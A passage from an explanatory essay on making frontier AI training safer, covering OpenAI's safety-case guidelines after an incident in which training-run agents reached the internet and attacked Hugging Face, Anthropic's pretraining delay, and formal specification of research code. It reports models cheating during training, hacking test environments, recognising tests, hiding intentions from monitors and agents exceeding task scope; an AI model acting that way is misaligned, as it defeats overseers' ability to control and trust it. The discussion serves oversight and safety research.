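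The evidence also goes out of date during the run. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack. A test from the first day would have been a poor guide to the model at the end. The laboratory should repeat its tests at fixed intervals and decide beforehand which results would stop the run.

### OpenAI's September guidelines

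On 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI gained limited internet access. According to IT之家, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. On 28 September, OpenAI published its early guidelines on safety cases for frontier training.

Much of the technical advice concerns the behaviour that rewards teach a model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants people and AI agents to look for faulty training tasks, and wants graders to penalise models that try to hack the test environment. Developers should track whether a model recognises it is being tested and set thresholds that block further work. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning could learn to hide its intentions from the people monitoring it.

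For containment, OpenAI recommends attacking its own systems with copies of the model from partway through training, after a safety analysis of the exercise. It also recommends storing transcripts where nobody can edit them. A serious alert should reach a person on duty, and the run should pause automatically if nobody responds in time.

A Chinese-language report by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives a fuller account of how people would use the safety case:

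1. The training team writes the case.
2. Another team member writes a dissent report that looks for holes in it and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
4. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check whether it is valid.
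5. If somebody finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, the company starts a plan to pause every run it affects.

The senior leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in performance reviews. After a serious incident, researchers look for its cause in the training process, and the company publishes the findings and notifies anyone affected outside the company.

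The plan to pause every affected run may be the most useful of these measures. It addresses the mistake made in July, when one team made a decision without relevant evidence that another team held. The plan will work only if each run's record lists the safety case the run relies on and the software it uses, so that anyone who finds a flaw can tell which runs to stop.

The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, which usually follows pretraining on large amounts of text, and they don't cover deployment. At the end of September, OpenAI was still putting them into practice. Its November description of the process is less definite about oversight. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions about whether protections are sufficient, and that a committee of the board may oversee them.

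### Anthropic's November commitments

Anthropic's main commitment is to delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November 2026. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes him as saying that the extra time would help Anthropic improve the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and "the quality of its alignment". Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from work on making models more capable.

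*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones. The worry is that a flawed model could pass its flaws on to its successor, or interfere with the successor's training, before anyone notices.

Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he proposes an initial 60 to 90 days during which a company could use a much more capable new model only for safety work, not to advance the next frontier models. In OpenAI's incident, about eight weeks passed between the first internal sighting in late May and the alert on 19 July. A 60-day wait would have just covered that period, but a 14-day wait would have ended long before the alert. This is only one case, and better monitoring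 should shorten the delay, but it suggests that two weeks is rather short.

A safety case sets out what must be true before work begins. Waiting six weeks or 14 days is not enough to clear the work to start. The extra weeks will help if the company uses them to collect evidence and is willing to wait longer if the evidence is bad. Diario TI reports that Anthropic may extend the training delay.

The measures are also easy to reverse. According to Diario TI, Amodei presents them as experiments, not permanent commitments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls them first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time". He also proposes that the law require companies to assess risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, not only when they release it.

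### Arguing for a decision already made

A team writing a safety case usually wants to start the run, and may already have reserved the computers and promised a release date. Critics of safety cases argue that people in this position will collect evidence for the answer they need and stop looking once they have enough.

The best-known example is a Royal Air Force Nrimrod that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's report on the official inquiry he led, concluded that the case was full of errors and had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for some 30 years, and they treated the work as paperwork.

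The usual reply is to have someone independent review the case. OpenAI's dissent report is a good version of this because it makes one person responsible for finding faults, whereas a reviewer asked only to approve a document can do that without finding any. But the Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had signed it off without properly checking the work.

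OpenAI's reviewers also work for OpenAI. A vice president who vetoes a run may delay a product colleagues have spent a year on, and a junior employee who writes a harsh dissent report still depends on the company for a job. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and called for clear procedures for working with outside experts. OpenAI disputes this, saying in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* that the three had broken rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

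Outsiders can't easily tell who is right about the dismissals. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who aren't sure what they may say will probably write milder dissent reports. A laboratory could reduce the pressure to soften a report by having someone outside the research division choose the dissenter, and by letting the dissenter send the report straight to the board.

Outside reviewers have different weaknesses. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports independent audits of risk reports but doubts that anyone could write requirements that a determined company couldn't easily game. He also asks who would choose the auditors and decide whether a report is good enough. An auditor who relies on the company for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Fixing the criteria before the evidence comes in, as in a preregistered analysis, would help.

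### What outsiders can check

Outsiders mostly learn about runs that went wrong. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, before OpenAI had connected it to its own models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, later investigated the agents' behaviour and published their own report. Readers could compare that report with OpenAI's account, but the incident it covered was already public.

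Ordinary clearances are much harder to check. Nobody outside Anthropic can easily confirm when pretraining would otherwise have begun, so outsiders have to rely on the company's account of the six-week delay. They also have to rely on OpenAI's account of whether anyone there has ever vetoed a run. Even the overseers' role has been unclear. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) had to ask OpenAI when its Safety and Security Committee learned of the breaches and what part it played in the investigation.

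Published rules are of limited help because many begin to apply only at a later stage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internal risks from models that get around oversight. The model that drove the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

Shared measurements would be useful if others could reproduce them. OpenAI's 30 November proposal would base capability limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's published figures come from internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories.

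Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company, could see much more. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some. In principle, they could read a safety case before the run starts and compare it with the run records. Thezvi writes that the labs have so far given less than the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

A company could make some of this checkable without revealing secrets. On the day a run starts, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the safety case and the dissent report, as a team can with a private preregistration, and give the documents to an evaluator. It could also publish how many runs its reviewers delayed, changed or refused each year. If that number were always zero, outsiders would have good reason to ask for a closer look.

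## Writing a specification for code

The probes, scorers and data filters behind a cleared run are ordinary programs, so a team can state exactly what each one must do. A data filter is a useful example because it is short and its mistakes are easy to miss. Before a team trains a model, the filter removes from the training data any question the team will later use to evaluate the model. If some questions stay in, the model may memorise the answers and score higher than its ability warrants.

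The team can specify this filter in several ways. The costs below are rough estimates for a function this small.

| Form | For the filter | Cost | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language | "Remove the evaluation questions from the training items" | A minute | Nothing, until somebody reads the code and judges it |
| Examples | From the items a, q, b, a and the question q, return a, b, a | A few minutes | Misreadings that the examples happen to expose |
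| Tests | A script that tries the filter on 50 such lists | An hour or so, plus upkeep | Errors on those 50 lists |
| Runtime checks | Code that inspects every result and stops if it is wrong | An hour or so, plus computing time on every run | The use of a wrong result, whatever the data |
| Formal conditions with a proof | Conditions that a verifier checks against the code | Days, and specialist knowledge | Errors on every input the specification covers |

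Tests miss more errors than programmers tend to expect. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) found that about a quarter of the AI-written fixes that passed every hidden test still failed on some other input. Tests work better when their writer has a specification. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026), a model wrote the same number of tests with and without a checklist of the rules the code should follow. With the checklist, the tests caught more real bugs and rejected far less correct code.

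A runtime check is nearly as good as a proof for a filter that runs once on one dataset, because the team only needs that one result to be right. A proof is worth more when the code will run unattended on data nobody has seen, or when stopping halfway would do damage.

### Building the filter's specification

Suppose a program must remove evaluation questions from the training list a, q, b, a, where q is the only evaluation question. Requiring only that no evaluation question remain in the result is not enough, because a program that returned an empty list would meet that condition.

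The team could add that every other item must stay. A program that also removed duplicates and returned a, b would still pass, so the condition has to say that each of these items must appear as many times as it did in the input. The program could still reorder the items and return a, a, b. The order can affect training, and other files may refer to items by position, so the team also requires the order to stay the same.

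The finished postcondition has three clauses:

1. No evaluation question remains.
2. Every other item appears as many times as it did before.
3. The remaining items are in their original order.

In symbols, with *T* for the training list, *Q* for the set of evaluation questions and *R* for the result:

1. For every *x* in *Q*, count(*x*, *R*) = 0.
2. For every *x* not in *Q*, count(*x*, *R*) = count(*x*, *T*).
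3. *R* is a subsequence of *T*, meaning that somebody could get *R* from *T* by deleting items without moving any.

These clauses allow only one correct output for each input. The first two fix how many copies of each item *R* contains. The third means that *R* comes from *T* by deletion alone, so the filter must delete the questions and nothing else.

The function also needs a precondition. If the file of questions fails to load, *Q* may be empty. The filter will then return the whole training list and satisfy all three clauses. The team can rule this out by requiring *Q* to contain at least one question. The caller is responsible for meeting the precondition, and the specification guarantees nothing if they don't, so it is sensible to have the program check it too.

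The team must also define when two items count as the same. If one extra space makes them different, a question could stay in the data without violating any clause of the specification. A paraphrased question would get through even if the comparison ignored spaces.

### Dafny, Verus and Lean

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Programmers write preconditions after the word "requires" and postconditions after "ensures". The filter's specification could look like this:

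```
method RemoveQuestions(items: seq<string>, questions: set<string>)
    returns (kept: seq<string>)
  requires questions != {}
  ensures forall x :: x in questions ==> x !in kept
  ensures forall x :: x !in questions ==>
            multiset(kept)[x] == multiset(items)[x]
  ensures IsSubsequence(kept, items)
```

The symbol "==>" means "implies", and "!in" means "is not in". A multiset records how many times each item occurs, so the second "ensures" is the clause about copies. The team has to write its own definition of IsSubsequence, which takes a few lines.

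Dafny turns the program and its conditions into logical formulas, and an automated solver tries to prove them, often with help from the programmer. *Dissect-and-Restore* (Wang, Guanciale and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that adds up a list from left to right. The natural definition of a sum is the first number plus the sum of the rest, and Dafny needs help to prove that the program always matches it. Reversing the definition would make the proof easier but the specification harder to read. The paper recommends keeping the clear version and leaving the extra proof to an AI model. This seems right, because people still have to read the specification to decide whether it describes what they want.

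Verus, a verifier for Rust, also uses "requires" and "ensures", but programmers attach them to Rust functions, so a team that already works in Rust can keep its language. Most AI research code is in Python. The verifier Nagini accepts similar conditions in Python, but only for a subset of the language and only if programmers declare the type of each value.

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, a tool that checks mathematical proofs. The programmer writes the specification as a statement about the inputs and the result. A person or an AI model then writes a proof, and Lean checks every step. This can take more work than using Dafny, but it doesn't depend on an automated solver finding the proof.

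Ma and colleagues use Lean to specify a fix for a charting program that cut off part of a histogram. The postcondition requires that every point lie within the chart's bounds and that each of the four bounds touch at least one point. Without the second condition, a program could return an enormous chart with the histogram in one corner.

### Drafts from a description

Researchers have tested whether AI models can write these conditions from a description in ordinary language, a task called autoformalization. The drafted conditions can be too weak, accepting wrong outputs, or too strong, rejecting correct ones.

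*CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models for both faults. The models wrote preconditions and postconditions as Python functions, and the researchers ran these on examples of right and wrong behaviour. On 2,494 short programming problems, the best model, GPT-5-mini, got 47.0 percent of its specifications entirely right. On 500 issues from large software projects, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, got 20.2 percent right. Its developer reports that the same model could write working code for 77.2 percent of such issues.

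On the short problems, the drafts tended to be too weak. Gemini 2.5 Pro's specifications accepted all the right examples for 88.1 percent of problems but rejected all the wrong ones for only 52.8 percent. On the large projects, the same model's drafts were more often too strong: 30.8 percent accepted all the right examples, and 53.0 percent rejected all the wrong ones.

Imperfect draft specifications still had some value. Qwen3-32B wrote ten programs for each short problem and used its own specification to choose one. Fewer than one in five of its specifications were entirely right, yet the chosen program was correct 73.9 percent of the time, compared with 71.2 percent for a random choice.

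These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better, but some formal languages remain difficult. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models write TLA+, a language for describing how a system may move from one state to the next. TLA+ would suit a rule such as "no run starts until two people have approved it". The strongest model was correct 16 percent of the time, or 26 percent when given the names it had to use.

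It isn't clear whether models have more trouble with preconditions or postconditions. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) reports that models handle preconditions better. However, Chen and colleagues traced about half of the errors on their short problems to wrong types or ranges, which they attribute mainly to badly specified inputs.

Models can also write a specification from existing code. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained small models to do this in Dafny, using the verifier's verdict as a reward. They found only about 1,200 usable Dafny programs online, so they had a larger model translate thousands more from Python. These specifications help people understand old code, but they can preserve its bugs. If the filter wrongly removed duplicates, a specification written from its code would require it to remove them.

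### Specifications that models write for themselves

A coding agent could write a formal specification first and then write code to satisfy it. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong et al., 2026) tested this with four models on 400 tasks in C, Java, Rust and Python. On average, a verifier accepted 71 percent of the programs, but only about 44 percent of tasks ended with both a verified program and a specification that covered the whole requirement. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5, reached about 60 percent, and 65.5 percent when it listed the requirements first and used the verifier's error messages to repair its code.

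If a specification is missing a clause, repairing the code can't add it. When DeepSeek V3.2 wrote C, repairs raised the number of verified programs from 34 to 60 out of 100, but the number that also covered the requirement rose only from 8 to 11. A fuller specification can also be harder to satisfy. In Rust, listing the requirements beforehand raised Kimi K2.7 Code's coverage from 70 to 76 percent, but the number of verified programs fell from 91 to 60.

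In *From Natural Language to Verified C*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) have a model write C code together with its conditions, which go in specially marked comments that the verifier Frama-C reads. One of their examples returns the first position of a number *x* in a list, or −1 if it isn't there. The specification requires that if the result is −1, *x* is nowhere in the list, and if the result is zero or more, *x* is at that position and at none before it. On their own, those conditions would allow a program that always returned −2, so a full specification must also limit the result to −1 or a position in the list.

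Their method gives the model detailed guidance on writing code that Frama-C can prove. They compared it with a single attempt and with a version that kept the repeated repairs but dropped the guidance:

| Task set | Single attempt | Repairs without guidance | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-X, 164 tasks | 5.5% | 13.4% | 44.5% |
| FM-Bench, 70 tasks | 44.3% | 44.3% | 80.0% |
| LiveCodeBench Lite, 201 tasks | 6.5% | 24.9% | 58.7% |

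The middle column is the fairer comparison, since many single attempts failed because Frama-C could not read the conditions. The success rates also rest on a lenient criterion. Wang, Sun and colleagues count a program as a success if it is verified and its specification captures at least one meaningful part of the task, so a filter whose specification has only the first clause might qualify.

Ma and colleagues offer the best evidence that the quality of the specification matters. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0 percent of 500 real software issues without a specification. It did no better when it first wrote its own formal specification, but it resolved 95.1 percent when the researchers gave it a correct one. The researchers had prepared the correct specifications from the known fixes and hidden tests. They screened them for anything that revealed the fix, but the specifications may still have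 described behaviour that the issues didn't mention.

They report that 56 percent of the model's own specifications passed their audit. They also report failure rates of 51 percent for specifications of resolved issues and 92 percent for those of unresolved ones, which would put the overall pass rate below 50 percent, so the figures can't all describe the same set of specifications. By either count, roughly half were faulty, usually because they covered only part of the required behaviour.

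### Working from a specification with coding agents

Many programmers now write a specification in ordinary language before a coding agent starts work. Makers of coding tools promote this as spec-driven development, and most claims about its benefits come from them.

*How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) gives a more independent test. In its experiment, 72 people each used ChatGPT to write one of two small Python programs, one of which suggests free meeting times. The first group could start immediately. The second first filled in a template with the goal, inputs, outputs, constraints and acceptance criteria, and its code failed only 8.7 percent fewer hidden tests than the first group's. The third also had to write down what must always hold, what the program must never do, how it handles unusual inputs and how it chooses between equally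 good answers, and its code failed 47.2 percent fewer tests than the first group's.

People without the fuller template also overestimated their code's performance on the hidden tests by about 23 percentage points. Those who used it made more cautious estimates, although their code was better.

The experiment probably favours the fuller template somewhat. The hidden tests included "plausible domain rules" that the task descriptions didn't state, so participants gained by guessing which rules the researchers had in mind. More detail also doesn't always help. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026), an exploratory study, found that less precise prompts improved the results on one set of programming problems.

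Working programmers report mixed results from giving agents a specification. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 21 programmers and 470,795 specification files from public projects. Most interviewees found that agents worked more reliably with a specification, but they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team in an online discussion reported that working from a specification used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) and took about twice as long, and the team couldn't show that the code was any better.

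Agarwal and colleagues suggest that programmers may benefit mainly from working out their goals before handing over the task. Onagh and Nayebi's results suggest that stating goals isn't enough, since the lighter template also included them. The gain came from the questions people usually skip, such as what happens when two answers are equally good.

Specifications also go out of date. If a specification sets logins to expire after 30 minutes and somebody later changes the code to 60, an agent that reads the old specification may change the code back. An estimated 77.6 percent of the specifications in Agarwal and colleagues' sample of active projects included details of how to build the software, often including function names. Such details change even when the intended behaviour doesn't, so keeping them in a separate file is safer.

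Most programmers who used these tools read only parts of their specifications or had another agent review them. If one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can end up in all three. A busy researcher should at least read the conditions for accepting the result.

A specification for an agent should also list what is out of scope. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a pilot by Qu and colleagues in which an agent never went beyond its task when the prompt listed what was in and out of scope, but did in 17.1 percent of runs without the list.

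Abdo and Brom studied their own use of a stricter process on nine pieces of work, with no comparison group. They approved each stage, a second agent reviewed each document, and the agent running the work had to stop if any file not mentioned in the plan changed. It recorded such changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped only four times. Most of the changes came from the researchers' own requests or from the computer system, so they did little harm. The stop rule was only an instruction to the model, so a laboratory that needs a rule to hold should enforce it with software that the agent can't edit.

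A short specification can be enough for a kind of program that is common in the model's training data. Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, had Claude Code build a coding agent from a 926-word description, and the new agent then built another from the same text. Training data includes many coding agents, so models can fill gaps in the description with standard choices. Laboratories have no standard rule for counting refusals, so the team has to write its rule down.

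### What a team can and can't specify

A team can specify a program completely if it can define the correct output in terms of what the program can access. AI research code varies a good deal in how far this is possible.

| Part | What the team can specify | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Data filter | The three clauses, for a stated definition of "same" | Whether any two questions test the same knowledge |
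| Scorer | The exact score for given answers, including refusals | Whether a free-text answer is a good one |
| Access rule | No request goes out unless its address is on the approved list | That the software underneath has no unknown flaws |
| Training program | Each item is used once per pass, and saved copies are complete | What the model will learn |
| Trained model | Its score on a named set of questions | Whether it is honest |

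The access rule depends on assumptions about other software. Ma and colleagues had to write down what they assumed about every existing function that a fix relied on, because proving those functions correct as well would have taken far too long. A laboratory has to do the same for its operating system and network. OpenAI's agents reached the internet in July through flaws in shared software, so a proof of the access rule that assumed this software was sound would not have stopped them.

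Honesty is harder to specify because it depends on what the model believes. A person who repeats a false rumour in good faith is honest but wrong, and the same could be true of a model. The condition "every answer is true" would therefore specify accuracy rather than honesty, and for many questions nobody could check it. An honesty condition would have to compare the model's answer with its belief, and researchers have no reliable way to read beliefs from the numbers that make up a model. It would also have to hold for every permitted input, which for a chatbot means almost any text.

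A team can still specify a narrower test of a model's honesty. For example, it could choose 500 questions that the model normally answers correctly, offer it a reward for lying, and require it to give the same answers at least 99 percent of the time. A dishonest model could pass by recognising the test. But the team can specify the software around the model without assuming that the model is honest. For example, it could require a person to approve every payment, whatever reason the model gives.

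## Checking that a specification says what was meant

The filter's three clauses allow exactly one output for each input, but that output might not be the one the team wanted, and a verifier won't detect the mismatch.

Software can help check whether a specification matches the team's intention, but it can't fully confirm that it does. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) describes a hypothetical perfect translator that turns any description into the formal specification that matches it best. If the user forgot to mention something, the specification would omit it too, so comparing the specification with the description wouldn't reveal the gap. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, concludes that only the user can say whether a specification is correct.

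Every practical check therefore compares the specification with a stand-in for the intention, such as a set of examples, a second description or a reader's judgement. The stand-in can contain the same misunderstanding as the specification, so it helps if it comes from someone who didn't write the specification.

### Dropping clauses from the filter

The team can test the filter's specification before anyone writes the filter. For example, if the training list is a, b, a, c and b is the evaluation question, the right output is a, a, c. The team then writes down four wrong outputs, each the result of a plausible mistake, and checks which clauses of the specification reject each one.

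| Output | Mistake | First clause | First two clauses | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [] | Everything is gone | Accepts | Reject | Reject |
| [a, c] | One copy of a is missing | Accepts | Reject | Reject |
| [a, c, a] | The order has changed | Accepts | Accept | Reject |
| [a, b, a, c] | b is still there | Rejects | Reject | Reject |

The first clause alone rejects one of the four, the first two together reject three, and all three reject all four. The full specification also accepts a, a, c, as it should. Without that check, a specification that rejected everything would appear correct.

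For a function this small, a script can try every possible output up to a certain length. There are 121 lists of at most four items made from a, b and c. The first clause accepts 31 of them, the first two clauses together accept three lists, and all three clauses together accept only the list a, a, c.

Checking all 121 outputs still covers only one input. Suppose someone adds a clause requiring the result to be shorter than the training list. The verdicts on all 121 outputs stay the same, because the right output has three items and the training list has four. But the specification is now too strong, because it rejects the right output when a training list contains no evaluation questions. The team should therefore vary the input as well. Useful cases include a training list with no evaluation questions, a training list with only evaluation questions, and an empty set of evaluation questions,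 which the precondition should reject.

None of these tests settles whether a paraphrase of b counts as b. Suppose b is "What is the boiling point of ethanol?" and a training item asks "At what temperature does ethanol boil?" The team wants to stop the model from memorising answers, so it should probably remove the paraphrase. But a chemistry textbook also gives the answer, and removing all such texts would take away knowledge that the evaluation is supposed to measure. Somebody who knows the evaluation's purpose has to decide what counts as the same. The team can then write that decision into the definition of "same", with examples of items that count and items that don't.

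### Right examples, wrong examples and altered programs

Lahiri recommends automating the kind of test in the table. Software takes an input with a known correct output and checks that the specification accepts the pair. It then changes the output and checks that the specification rejects the new pair.

In one of his examples, GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and allowed no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong", but the automated test showed that it always accepted an empty result, because no clause required the result to include the shared elements. The filter's first clause has the same fault. Across all the specifications, the automated tests found three wrong labels and two inconsistent specifications that the human reviewers had missed.

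The wrong outputs should resemble the results of mistakes that programmers make, because almost any specification would reject a random word. A better source is a working program deliberately altered to, for example, skip the last item or remove duplicates. If the specification accepts the altered program's output, it may be too weak. A person still has to check these cases, since some alterations don't affect the output and some tasks have several right answers.

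Someone also has to decide which outputs are correct. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) splits a description into individual requirements and tests each one separately, which makes a missing requirement easier to spot. The expected outputs come from a reference program, possibly written by an AI model, and any bugs in that program carry over into the tests.

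TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, instead asks the user what the code should do. It generates several programs from a request, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks about those. If the request is to find the elements that two lists share, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A no means that the user doesn't want repeats. In a study of 15 professional developers working on short problems, the share who judged AI-written code correctly rose from 40 to 84 percent when they used TiCoder.

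This is a good use of a person's time, but it depends on the programs giving different outputs. If every candidate filter compared exact text, TiCoder would have no basis for asking about the paraphrase.

### Verus-SpecBench

Programming contests are a rich source of realistic mistakes. On the contest site Codeforces, participants can "hack" a rival's program by finding an input that breaks it. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, used these hacks and the site's official tests to build Verus-SpecBench, a set of 581 tasks in which a model reads a contest problem and writes a specification for Verus. They then run the specification on four kinds of test:

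- valid inputs, which the precondition should accept (a median of 97 per problem)
- invalid inputs, which it should reject (12)
- right outputs, which the postcondition should accept (93)
- wrong outputs, which it should reject (29)

A specification counts as correct only if it passes every test. The models could run the verifier and revise their drafts, but they had only three of the tests beforehand, all examples of correct behaviour.

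Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8 percent of the specifications right, GPT-5.3-Codex 57.8 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 51.1 percent. Three open models got between 21.5 and 25.5 percent. If the researchers had tested only whether the specifications accepted correct behaviour, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6 percent. About a quarter of its specifications that passed this test were too weak, because they also accepted incorrect behaviour.

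The researchers had GPT-5.3-Codex write ordinary Python programs for 187 problems it had specified wrongly, and it solved 153 of them. A team therefore can't assume that a model that writes good code can also state what the code should do.

Complicated specifications caused some of the errors. In one task, Gemini's elaborate postcondition about combining intervals rejected valid answers, while Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a simpler one that was correct.

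Asking a model to judge the specifications worked less well than running tests. GPT-5.3-Codex approved 49 of 191 faulty specifications that it had written, or 26 percent. A different model might catch more, since it would be less likely to share the first model's misunderstanding.

These results probably overstate how well the models would specify research code, which should be harder than specifying short, precisely worded contest problems. They probably also underrate the models, because many of the open models' drafts failed on Verus syntax errors, which reveal little about whether the models understood the problem. A draft that passed may still have faults that the tests did not expose.

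The terms "sound" and "complete" can mislead because researchers define them in opposite ways. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues call a specification "sound" if it rejects everything wrong and "complete" if it accepts everything right. Lahiri swaps the two terms. It is clearer to call a specification "too weak" if it accepts something wrong and "too strong" if it rejects something right.

### Comparing one specification with another

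If an expert has already written a specification for the same task, software can check whether a new draft agrees with it. This is mostly useful for measuring how well a model writes specifications, since a team that has the expert's version doesn't need the draft. Expert specifications also take a lot of work to write. Verina, a benchmark that includes them, has only 189 problems.

An option that takes less work is to have an AI model formalize the same description in different ways and compare the drafts. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes one such method. On two sets of programming problems, the specifications it accepted were more often correct than those that three other methods accepted. But if the description never mentions paraphrases, every draft may cover only exact text.

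*AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of the same postcondition. Its system, AuXSpec, writes specifications in Lean, where a postcondition can express that a sum is a multiple of *k* by stating that some whole number *n* exists for which the sum equals *n* × *k*. A computer can't test this by trying every whole number, so AuXSpec adds a second version that a computer can run, such as one that divides the sum by *k* and checks the remainder. A proof then shows that the two versions agree on every valid input, so researchers can run as many examples as they like on the second version and apply the results to the first.

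They did this for 3,037 problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. Trying to write these proofs exposed errors in 31 problems that had already passed the tests and a review by AI judges. That is only 1 percent, but more problems may contain errors, because the proof can't reveal a misunderstanding that both versions share.

One of the researchers then compared 300 of the problems with their original descriptions, without help from a model. This review and a later round of proofs found errors in 22 problems, including ten errors in the accompanying programs. The 300 problems had 14 known errors in their specifications:

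| How the error came to light | Errors |
|---|---|
| Human review only | 9 |
| Proof attempt only | 2 |
| Both | 3 |

In the nine cases that only the review caught, the researchers had already proved that the two versions agreed, but both were wrong. One of the errors the reviewer missed came from how Lean groups the parts of a condition. The specification looked right to a person but rejected every output.

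The reviewer caught three of the five errors that the proof attempts exposed. Five errors is a small sample, and these may have been unusually hard to see. But if the reviewer missed a similar share of the other errors, about six more faulty specifications remain among the 300.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues also trained two models to write specifications in this format. On the 300 problems, the larger one passed the automatic checks on its first attempt 65.7 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5, the best of the general models they tried, did so 57.7 percent of the time. The training used similar checks, which may have given the larger model an advantage. On Verina, a more independent test because it uses the experts' specifications, the larger model scored 84.5 percent and Claude Opus 5 scored 77.8 percent.

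Two of the researchers then examined 100 of the trained models' specifications that had passed every automatic check. They didn't know which model had written each one, and they judged 90 to be correct. All ten errors were in the part that defines valid inputs. The proof of agreement held for 99.2 percent of the accepted specifications, but it takes the definition of a valid input as given, so it is a poor test of that definition.

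If one accepted specification in ten is wrong, and the errors are independent, a project that relies on 20 of them has a 12 percent chance (0.9²⁰) that all are right. The error rate for research code could be higher, because LeetCode problems come with precise descriptions and reference solutions, and the reviewers were checking their own team's work.

### Translating code back into ordinary language

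The person who knows what a program is for often can't read Lean, or even Python. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) translates the finished program into structured English so that this person can check it. The "literate programming" in the title is an older idea that people should write programs for other people to read.

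Fixed rules do most of the translation, converting each condition and loop as written, because an AI model's summary might describe what the program was supposed to do and leave out the mistake. A model translates only the parts that would otherwise be unreadable, such as calls to software libraries. For the filter, the translation might include the line "If item is not in questions, add item to kept". A reader who cared about paraphrases could see that the program doesn't check for them.

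Another step matches sentences in the user's request to lines in the translation. The system highlights any sentence or line without a match and asks the user about it, because the program may have skipped a requested step or may do something the user never asked for.

Yuan and colleagues first checked whether mistakes would be visible in such a translation. They collected about 200 bugs from each of two models on 148 programming tasks, and two programmers judged that 82 to 83 percent were visible. Of those, 44 to 47 percent arose because the user hadn't said in the request what they wanted, so comparing the code with the request more carefully wouldn't have settled those cases.

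With the full method, the share of programs that passed the benchmarks' tests rose from 28.7–73.2 percent to 65.4–93.5 percent, depending on the model and the tasks. In most of these trials, however, the "user" was another AI model. It could answer only the questions it received, but it had the reference solution, so the intended behavior was never in doubt and fatigue was not a factor.

Eight people tried the method, half of them with little programming experience. Each worked on eight tasks, two with this method and six with three rival methods. The method improved their programs too, but noticeably slowed them down on short tasks. With GPT-5.4, the system asked about nine questions per general programming task and 86 per finance task. About 55 percent of the finance questions led to a change in the code, so many were worth asking, but most people will pay less attention to the last questions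 than to the first. The researchers didn't separately test whether the translations were faithful to the code.

Some of the remaining failures came from the benchmark's tests rather than the program. One task was to write a program that deletes certain files and records their names in a log. The tests also required a particular logging function that wasn't mentioned in the request, so a program could do everything the user asked and still fail.

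### Benchmark tests that reject right answers

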